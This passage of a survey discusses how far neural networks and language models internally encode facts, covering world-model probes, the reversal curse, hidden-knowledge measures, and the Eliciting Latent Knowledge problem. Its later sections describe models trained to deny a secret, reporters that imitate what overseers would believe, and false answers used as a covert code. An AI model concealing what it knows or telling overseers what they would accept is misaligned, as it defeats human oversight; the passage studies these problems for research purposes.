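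They then "teleported" the taxi by editing its encoded position. In each of 200 test scenes, the taxi was one move from its destination, and the edit placed it at a different intersection, also one move away but requiring a different turn. The network chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of scenes, compared with none without the edit and 8% when the edit used randomly chosen intersections. The network also encodes streets. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted the direction encoding an intersection and then gave the network a legal move, the intersection whose direction grew most was the correct next one for 76.6% of streets.

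The network makes illegal turns because the directions it uses to represent intersections overlap. There are more than 4,500 of these directions, and 90% of their variation lies in 244 dimensions. On unfamiliar kinds of journey, the signal for the true intersection weakens, and the signal for a wrong one can become the strongest. The network then chooses a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection but may be illegal at the true one. The test journeys used to draw the map were unfamiliar because their endpoints were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training.

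Strengthening the correct intersection's direction after every move raised the share of test journeys without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. It also raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69, still well short of 1. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which had failed the compression test, and could read the correct shared intersection after both routes in every pair. The failures therefore don't seem to come from confusing the two routes' endpoints.

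Their defence covers only the random-walk network. In the two networks trained on shortest paths, they could identify just 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections with 90% accuracy. These figures aren't directly comparable with the probe results in the table, which are averages over examples and come from a different decoding method. Vafa and colleagues' verdict still looks right for the shortest-path networks. For the random-walk network, the verdict depends on what one wants to know. Algorithmic knowledge depends on the answers a procedure gives, so the network lacks it wherever its turns are wrong, even if its internal map is good, but someone who wants to repair the network needs to know that the map is there.

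### Orbits without gravity

A network might also encode enough for one task but not for related ones. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted later positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then *fine-tuned* it (trained it further on a small set of new examples) to output the force of gravity on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them.

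The fine-tuned network predicted forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues used a program to find the formula that best described its outputs, and got a different formula for each sample of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues use a general test called an *inductive bias probe*, which doesn't read activations. They fine-tune a network on many small artificial tasks whose answers depend only on the underlying state, such as the position on an Othello board. A network that has organised its knowledge around that state should give matching answers for different games that reach the same board, and should often give different answers for different boards. The Othello networks instead tended to treat different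 boards alike when the legal next moves were the same. When one network was fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, it often got tiles wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves.

Beckmann and colleagues found similar grouping in the taxi network. For 91% of intersections, the intersection's direction was closer to the average for intersections with the same legal moves than to the average for any other group. The intersections were still distinguishable. The grouping also made mix-ups less harmful, since a turn that was legal at the wrong intersection was often legal at the right one. Grouping by legal moves is therefore not evidence that a network fails to distinguish states within a group.

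The orbit result needs similar caution because fine-tuning shows what a network learns readily from a few examples. A network could encode masses and distances in a form that a little fine-tuning doesn't exploit. Vafa and colleagues chose the test because people use such networks for new tasks, and information that fine-tuning can't bring out is of little help for those tasks.

### What competence implies about the environment

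Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that some agents must have learned how their environment works, whatever they look like inside. They define a *world model* as a table of approximate probabilities P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. It can get from any state to any other, it has at least two actions, and the probabilities never change.
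- A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the dock, then press the button", or a choice between several such sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's *depth*.
- The agent always takes the same action given the same goal and history. For every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

An analyst who can only ask which action the agent would take can then compute an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

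|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an outcome with a probability of one half and an agent with δ = 0, the error is at most 0.1 at depth 51 and at most 0.01 at depth 5,001.

The analyst gets the estimate by offering the agent choices. Suppose a stiff locker door opens with some unknown probability each time a robot pushes it. The analyst gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can turn left first and then have the door open on at most k of its next 100 pushes, or turn right first and then have the door open on more than k. A competent robot chooses the more likely alternative, so it turns right when k is small and switches to left as k increases. If it switches at about k = 30, the door opens on about 30% of pushes. The analyst needs only the first turn for each k, so the robot never has to push the door.

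Richens and colleagues tested a version of this method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became able to achieve deeper goals. They also prove that if an agent's goals extend only to the next step, its choices place no useful limits on the probabilities, even if the agent is optimal.

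*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below 1/2. An agent that decides its first turn by tossing a coin can reach δ = 1/2 while revealing nothing. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough for deterministic agents, and that the error then shrinks faster, in proportion to log n/n.

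The theorem also holds for agents that can't fully observe their environment. Oddly, even if every state looks the same to the agent, its choices must still reveal the probabilities. This is because the goals refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. It can also wander at random indefinitely, since delay isn't penalised. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing how the underlying states change.

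The theorem that Richens and colleagues prove assumes that an agent is competent but lets its environment vary. An agent that makes particular choices could be competent only in environments whose transition probabilities are close to particular values, so its choices carry information about which environment it is in. If an analyst instead treated the probabilities as background constraints, they would be the same in every possible world, and under the definition of implicit knowledge every agent would trivially carry that information. Richens and colleagues say that their result doesn't support "deeper epistemological claims" about what an agent knows. The analyst calculates the probabilities, and the agent may have no procedure for stating a probability or planning with one. They also point out that an agent might have an accurate world model but plan badly with it, in which case a probe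 could find what their method would miss.

### When such a state counts as a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for calling an internal state of a large language model (LLM) a belief. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

- *Accuracy*: the state is mostly right about matters on which the model should have learned the truth.
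- *Coherence*: the beliefs it yields are consistent with one another and don't change when someone rephrases a sentence without changing its meaning.
- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading the state works for different subjects, such as cities and arithmetic.
- *Use*: the model uses the state as one would use a belief in determining its output.

Beliefs would help a model succeed because they are accurate, but accuracy is not enough to identify them. Researchers have to train and test probes on settled facts, where "true" coincides with "true and easy to verify online" and with "accepted by scientists", so a probe's accuracy can't show which of these it detects. In one case, probes that seemed to detect truth were over 80% accurate on common facts, but their accuracy dropped to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of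 France".

We can test for coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer won't hold that it is both even and odd. Coherence also rules out treating "A and B" differently from "B and A", a fault that Levesque had found in bare lists of sentences. But what most Westerners believe may be about as coherent as the truth, so a coherent state might represent those beliefs instead of the truth.

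Some evidence counts against uniformity. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements could differ between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as partly a practical requirement, because researchers would have little use for a belief they had to locate again for each sentence.

One proposed test of whether a model uses a belief is to edit its internal representation of that belief and see whether its behavior changes. If pushing the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity makes the model recommend a newspaper instead of an umbrella in the rain, this is evidence that the model relied on the belief. In general, though, how an edit should change behavior depends on what the model is trying to do. An honest system and a deceptive one would both benefit from true beliefs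 but would say different things.

Chalmers's long-term goal is *thought logging*, a running record of a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes to propositions. A system that represents a coming war might be predicting the war or aiming for it, and a probe that detects only the content wouldn't distinguish the two. The record would have to be selective, since a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests including only attitudes that are active at the time, which a neural network would encode in its activations, and leaving out the inactive ones encoded in its weights.

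Standard probing needs a separate probe for each proposition, so it can't find one that nobody thought to look for. Feng and colleagues have begun to address this by training probes for names, for countries, and for which name goes with which country. Together, these probes can read out propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy" without a separate probe for each name-country pair.

Chalmers also allows for *generalised* attitudes that don't require sentences or a mind. In this sense, a thermostat can represent the temperature, although it failed Smith's test for stored knowledge, and the random-walk taxi network can represent its position. The network's intersection directions are accurate, the network uses them, and nearly all of them can be read with the same method. But Herrmann and Levinstein's test of coherence across logical combinations can't be applied, because the network's only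 inputs are places and turns, so it can't be given "not" or "or".

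## When does a language model encode a fact that it does not state?

A language model can encode a fact in its internal state without stating it, for three reasons. It may be unable to compute the answer from what it encodes. It may be able to compute the answer but not show this in its usual output. Or someone may have trained it to withhold the answer. Researchers who study these cases use "know" in several senses, so their figures are not directly comparable.

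### Facts learned in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned language models on facts about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in only one order, with the name always before the description or always after it. When a prompt gave the second half of such a sentence and asked for the first, the models were no more likely to produce the right answer than a random word, according to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024).

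Such a model still holds the information. An analyst with a list of the invented names could ask the model for each name's description and note which name yields "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The model's weights therefore determine the answer, much as the number in the courier robot's register determines the codes. In both cases the answer is hard to find, although a candidate is easy to check. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) distinguishes this difficulty, which concerns facts stored in the weights, from the easier task of reversing a fact that the prompt supplies.

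The reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of words, because most facts are rare however large the collection of text, according to *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024). In the same paper, models trained on each text both forwards and backwards, with names kept intact, did far better on reversal tasks. The training objective also matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, and 0% for Llama, which learns by predicting the next word. But *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports raising a small next-word predictor's reversal accuracy from near zero to 50% by changing only the mix of training data.

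In a series of controlled studies, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li separated storing a fact from using it. For *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1* (2023), they trained models on biographies of fictional people. Models that had seen only one version of each biography could recite the text but could not learn to answer questions about the people in it, whereas models that had seen each biography in several wordings could learn to. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (2023), models that could state a person's date of birth still did badly on simple questions that depended on it, such as whether the month was an even number, unless they wrote the date out first. They also failed to identify a person from their attributes.

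Under the definition of algorithmic knowledge, these models did not know the facts they could not produce, even if they could recite the sentences those facts follow from. Konolige's deduction model leads to the same conclusion for a different reason. It would count the recited sentences as stored beliefs and explain the failures by missing inference rules.

### What newer models and written-out reasoning changed

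Large models now store most of the facts in such tests. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using two definitions based only on the models' answers:

- A model *encodes* a fact if it usually gets the fact right when it sees the original article up to the point where the fact appears. It may either complete the sentence or answer a question placed there, and it may not reason first.
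- A model *knows* a fact if it usually answers each of four questions correctly, without the article. Two ask about the fact in its original direction and two in reverse.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3, among the strongest models at the time, encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without written reasoning, such models still failed to know 25–33% of them. The definition of knowing is strict, since a model that answers both direct questions but misses one reverse question doesn't count as knowing the fact. Still, the failures followed a pattern. Obscure facts were only a few percentage points less likely to be encoded than popular ones, but often more than 25 points less likely to be recalled.

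More surprisingly, models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer, but no worse when they had to pick it from a list. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is a failure of recall rather than missing knowledge. On this account, many reversal failures in large models are examples of the second case, in which the model can reach the answer under other conditions. However, a list spares the model some of the work of finding the answer, as a query containing the codes did for the robot that could only multiply.

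Many newer models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. When the 13 models did so, they recovered 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but did not otherwise know. This is unexpected for questions that require no reasoning, such as which band played its first gig at a certain club. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) investigated why it happens, using models whose reasoning could be switched on and off. The study sampled up to 100 answers to each question and measured how often at least one was right. Reasoning raised this rate for every model, and nearly doubled it in some cases.

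Part of the gain from reasoning comes from extra computation alone. One experiment replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with this filler on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the sentence only once helped less, as did very long filler, and no amount of filler matched real reasoning.

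The rest of the gain comes mostly from related facts that the model writes down while reasoning. With reasoning switched off, the model still showed most of the improvement when it was given a short list of these facts, extracted from its reasoning, without any statement that gave away the answer. But a model can also invent intermediate facts, and reasoning that contained invented facts was much more likely to end in a wrong answer.

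The weights are the same with reasoning on or off, so the comparison changes how much the model can compute but not what it has stored. Duc's time-limited knowledge describes the result well, since a model may know a fact within a thousand words of reasoning but not within ten. Reasoning does not always retrieve a stored fact. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) trained a model to propose candidate names and check each against what it remembered about that person, which is roughly what the analyst with the list of names would do. The model improved on the original reversal task but still did worse than a model that had the facts in its prompt. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that, by default, models don't search their memories as well as they could. Telling them to think step by step helped slightly, and further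 training also helped.

### Answers that a model can rank but not produce

A model's activations may distinguish a right answer from a wrong one when its output does not. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this idea into a definition that applies to both. Take a question and a set of plausible answers, some correct and some incorrect, and let S be any method that uses the model to give each answer a score. The model's knowledge of the fact according to S is

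K(S) = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer).

A score is *external* if it depends only on the probabilities the model assigns to words, and *internal* if it can also use the model's activations. A model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

One example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows three scores from Google's Gemma 2 9B.

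| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it true | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

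The probe scores both correct answers above all four incorrect ones, so by the probe's scores the model knows the fact perfectly. But the definition depends only on the order of the scores. The probe gives even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being right, so anyone who used it to accept or reject individual answers would reject them all.

The full study used about 1,700 questions, which asked who is married to whom, who wrote a book, which company made a product, or which company released a recording. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each of three models and had another language model mark them. They trained a linear probe on separate questions. For every model and subject, the probe measured more knowledge than any external score did. The difference averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B.

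The best external score always came from asking the model whether a proposed answer was true. Llama's gap was small largely because this method worked well on it. Anyone who can suggest the answer can therefore recover some of what a model fails to write, without using a probe.

In 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the correct answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer in 9% of questions, although the model had never produced it. The probe is unlikely to have just learned to give high scores to answers the model is likely to produce, because such a probe would have ranked these answers near the bottom. The absence of correct answers from the samples also limits how much repeated sampling can help. Choosing the answer the probe ranked highest among 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached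 32.0% if the correct answer had always been on the list.

This is knowledge in the sense of usable information. A linear predictor can extract the ranking from the activations, but the experiment does not show that the model has a procedure that uses it. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) instead counts a fact as latent knowledge if at least one of 50 sampled answers is right. That test excludes the most deeply hidden facts in *Inside-Out*.

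The gap also varies with the kind of question. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) finds it smaller on tests of factual knowledge than on tests of reasoning and bias. On one bias test, the correct answer was "undetermined" about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B chose it in 13–27% of cases, and probes on its activations chose it in 38–51%. The model tended to give a definite answer even when its activations indicated that the answer could not be determined.

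### Whose knowledge does the probe find?

A probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly may have learned only which questions are hard. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested this by training two probes to predict one model's mistakes, one on that model's activations and one on another model's. On randomly chosen questions, the second probe did about as well as the first. The first probe did better only on factual questions where the models disagreed, with an advantage of about 5%. It had no advantage on mathematics questions, even where they disagreed. So a probe's accuracy on randomly chosen questions greatly overstates how much the probe reveals about the particular model.

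The activations may also track something other than truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) studies false answers that come from strong associations in the training data, such as naming the city where a singer became famous as the singer's birthplace. The model computes these answers much as it computes facts it has learned correctly, and its activations in the two cases largely overlap. The paper concludes that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. Standard probes can therefore detect guesses but miss falsehoods that the model has learned.

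*Inside-Out* partly avoids both problems because its probe ranks answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty can't help the probe. A strong false association could still raise a wrong answer in the ranking.

### Models trained to withhold a fact

To study the third case, researchers need models known to have a fact that they don't state. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) created three kinds in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. One gives hints about a secret word, one follows an encoded instruction, and one tailors its advice to a user of a particular gender. All three learned to deny or refuse to reveal the secret when asked directly. On tasks that required the secret, each did about as well as an ordinary model that had the secret in its prompt.

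A smaller language model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret using various techniques. The most successful techniques used only text and got the model with the secret to write something other than the kind of reply in which it had learned to keep it. With these, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time for two of the three kinds of model. The secret word was harder to extract. Techniques that read activations usually helped too, but less.

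The techniques based on activations did worse on direct questions because a model can refuse to answer without computing anything that involves the secret. Its weights still encode the secret, but its activations often don't. These techniques looked much better in an earlier version of the experiment because two kinds of model were trained almost entirely on conversations about the secret, which biased their activations towards it whatever the topic. Mixing in unrelated conversations removed the bias.

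Here, a model "knows" a fact if it uses it. The secret is available for one task and not for another, as in the tables that Elga and Rayo use to describe people's beliefs. The result may not carry over to models that come to conceal something without anyone intending it. Each model learned its secret in a single round of fine-tuning, and a longer ordinary conversation might have revealed it.

### The vault and the reporter

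Cywiński and colleagues could check the auditor's guesses because they had planted the secrets. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), ask how to get a true answer when nobody can check it. This problem is usually called ELK.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the example of a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's many locks and devices. It chooses plans using a *predictor*, a network trained to forecast what the vault's camera will show if the system carries out a given sequence of actions. People watch the forecast videos, and the system picks a plan whose video they like. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a picture of it. A predictor that forecasts this video correctly presumably encodes the fact that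 somebody will tamper with the camera, because otherwise it would have forecast an empty pedestal.

One remedy is to add a *reporter*, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, but at least two kinds of reporter would answer those cases correctly. The *direct translator* finds the part of the predictor's state that corresponds to the diamond and converts it into words. For instance, if the predictor keeps a record of what is at every point in space, the translator searches that record for the diamond. The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the forecast video from the predictor and computes what a person who saw them would believe.

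| Case | In the training data? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the diamond stays, and the camera shows it | yes | yes | yes |
| a thief takes it in full view | yes | no | no |
| a thief takes it, and the camera shows a convincing fake | no | no | yes |

The two reporters give the same answers on all the training data, so training on answers alone does not favour the translator. If the people who label the data make any mistakes, training favours the simulator, because the simulator reproduces them.

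Labelling harder cases doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one person plans a break-in that would fool other people, and labels the video with what really happened. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer will get some answers wrong, but one that simulates a person who checks for every trick a human could think of will get them right. That reporter will still miss a trick that no human could understand. Giving the labellers AI assistants has the same weakness, since the reporter can simulate a person with assistants.

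Christiano and colleagues also considered penalties on the reporter's internal workings. A penalty on size could fail to rule out the human simulator, even though the simulator has to contain a model of how people think, because the translator grows with the predictor and could be larger than the simulator if the predictor is large enough. Another penalty would favour reporters that rely on early stages of the predictor's computation, since the predictor presumably computes what happens to the diamond before it computes what the camera shows. Their counterexample is a thief who tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody can detect it. The predictor then computes what people will believe before it computes whether the diamond is gone.

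"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" doesn't formally define what the predictor knows, but it lists signs that together make a strong case that the predictor knows a fact. One sign is that some feature of the predictor's computation reliably tracks the fact and improves its forecasts by doing so. This condition is stronger than implicit knowledge. If the camera films an encrypted note, the video may determine the note's contents, but a predictor that can't decrypt the note has nothing for a reporter to translate. The condition is weaker than explicit knowledge of the answer, because the predictor has no procedure for answering questions until somebody trains a reporter. The vault's owners also lack the exact model of the environment that van der Meyden and Vardi's method requires.

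*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, restricts the problem to questions with unambiguous answers. In the discussion of the report, Charlie Steiner objected that even "the same diamond" depends on how people model the world, so a strange enough plan might exploit the details of that model. One reply was that we can describe simple toy universes in which the diamond has clearly left the room, although nothing a person there could do would reveal it. Such cases are enough to show that a training method fails, but they don't show how to separate clear cases from ambiguous ones.

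### Proposals and counterexamples

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions. *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, of which 32 won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Including honourable mentions, the awards totalled $274,000. A proposal won a prize if it overcame the counterexamples already listed, and the centre then described a new counterexample for each family of winners.

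One family of proposals would reward the reporter when its answers help another AI system, on the assumption that true answers are more useful than a simulated person's beliefs. But a reporter could encode useful information in false answers. For example, its answers about things nobody can check, such as events on the far side of the moon, could serve as a code.

A proposal by Sam Marks relies on continuity. In an imagined series of thefts, the thief puts a fake picture in front of the camera more and more quickly, until the movement fits between two frames of the video. Each theft hardly differs from the one before, so a translator's answers should hardly change, but the human simulator's answer would flip from "stolen" to "safe" at the first theft that the camera misses. Training could therefore penalise abrupt changes in the answers. The proposal fails if the predictor stores its picture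 of the world as something like sentences, where adding the word "not" changes the state only slightly but greatly changes its meaning.

Others suggested training a series of reporters alongside predictors of increasing ability. The first predictor would be simple enough to translate easily, and each new reporter would need only a small adjustment. This could fail if a predictor starts to forecast in an entirely new way, because the reporter would then need a whole new part to translate it, and simulating a person might be easier.

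The centre wants a method that works however the predictor turns out, so these counterexamples show only that a method could fail. They are not evidence that ordinary training usually produces human simulators. In the original report, Christiano estimated that there was perhaps a 50% chance that such a method exists.

### Looking for truth without labels

If human labels teach a reporter to imitate humans, it might help to use no labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), by Collin Burns and colleagues, introduced a method that does this, called *contrast-consistent search*. It turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one with the answer "Yes" and one with "No", and records the model's activations for each. A probe then assigns the statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. Training minimises the average of

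(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term pushes one of the probabilities towards 0. Before training, the method subtracts the average difference between statements ending in "Yes" and statements ending in "No", because otherwise the probe could just detect the final word.

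Truth satisfies this test, but so do many other properties. Suppose a probe detects whether a question mentions an animal. For questions that do, it gives the "Yes" statement probability 1 and the "No" statement probability 0, and for all other questions it does the reverse. This probe has zero loss even though it doesn't track truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that any yes-or-no property of the questions yields a zero-loss probe in the same way. Its experiments show that the method tends to find whichever property is most prominent in the activations. For example, when one of two irrelevant words was added at random to each text, the probe could end up detecting which word was added.

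*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove such distractions before training the probe. This helps with irrelevant words but not with widely shared beliefs. As Herrmann and Levinstein pointed out, those beliefs may be about as coherent as the truth. A language model has to predict text by many people, so its activations could represent a simulated speaker's opinion as clearly as the truth. The method's consistency test alone therefore can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator.

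If labels come from the right cases, they may work better than the vault example suggests. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes could usually recover the correct answer from the middle layers even when the output was wrong. This is direct evidence that a reporter can follow the model's state rather than its output. But people could already compute and label the correct answers, so the probes did not have to translate anything outside human understanding.

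### The position in 2026

Recent work on finding such knowledge mostly uses facts that the researchers can check. *Structured but Silent* (2026) extends the comparison of probes with stated answers beyond factual truth, to a model's judgement of which abilities a request requires. *MechELK* (2026) combines methods for locating a fact in a model's activations, intervening to test whether the model uses it, and eliciting it. It reports finding the knowledge in 78.3% of cases in which the model's output was wrong or evasive. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows, on the theory that a model can interpret its own state better than an outside decoder can. Like the reporter, a persona trained on answers that people have checked could learn to predict what those people would accept.

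*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) still presents the translator and the simulator as the problem to solve. It trains a model on judgements from evaluators of varying quality, tells the model how good each evaluator is, and asks it to answer as it would for an ideal one. Some entrants for the 2022 prize had proposed much the same method. The centre objected that a model might learn how the labels depend on the stated quality only over the range it has seen, and behave unpredictably beyond it. An ideal evaluator is beyond that range, because no training label can come from an evaluator who sees everything that happens in the vault.
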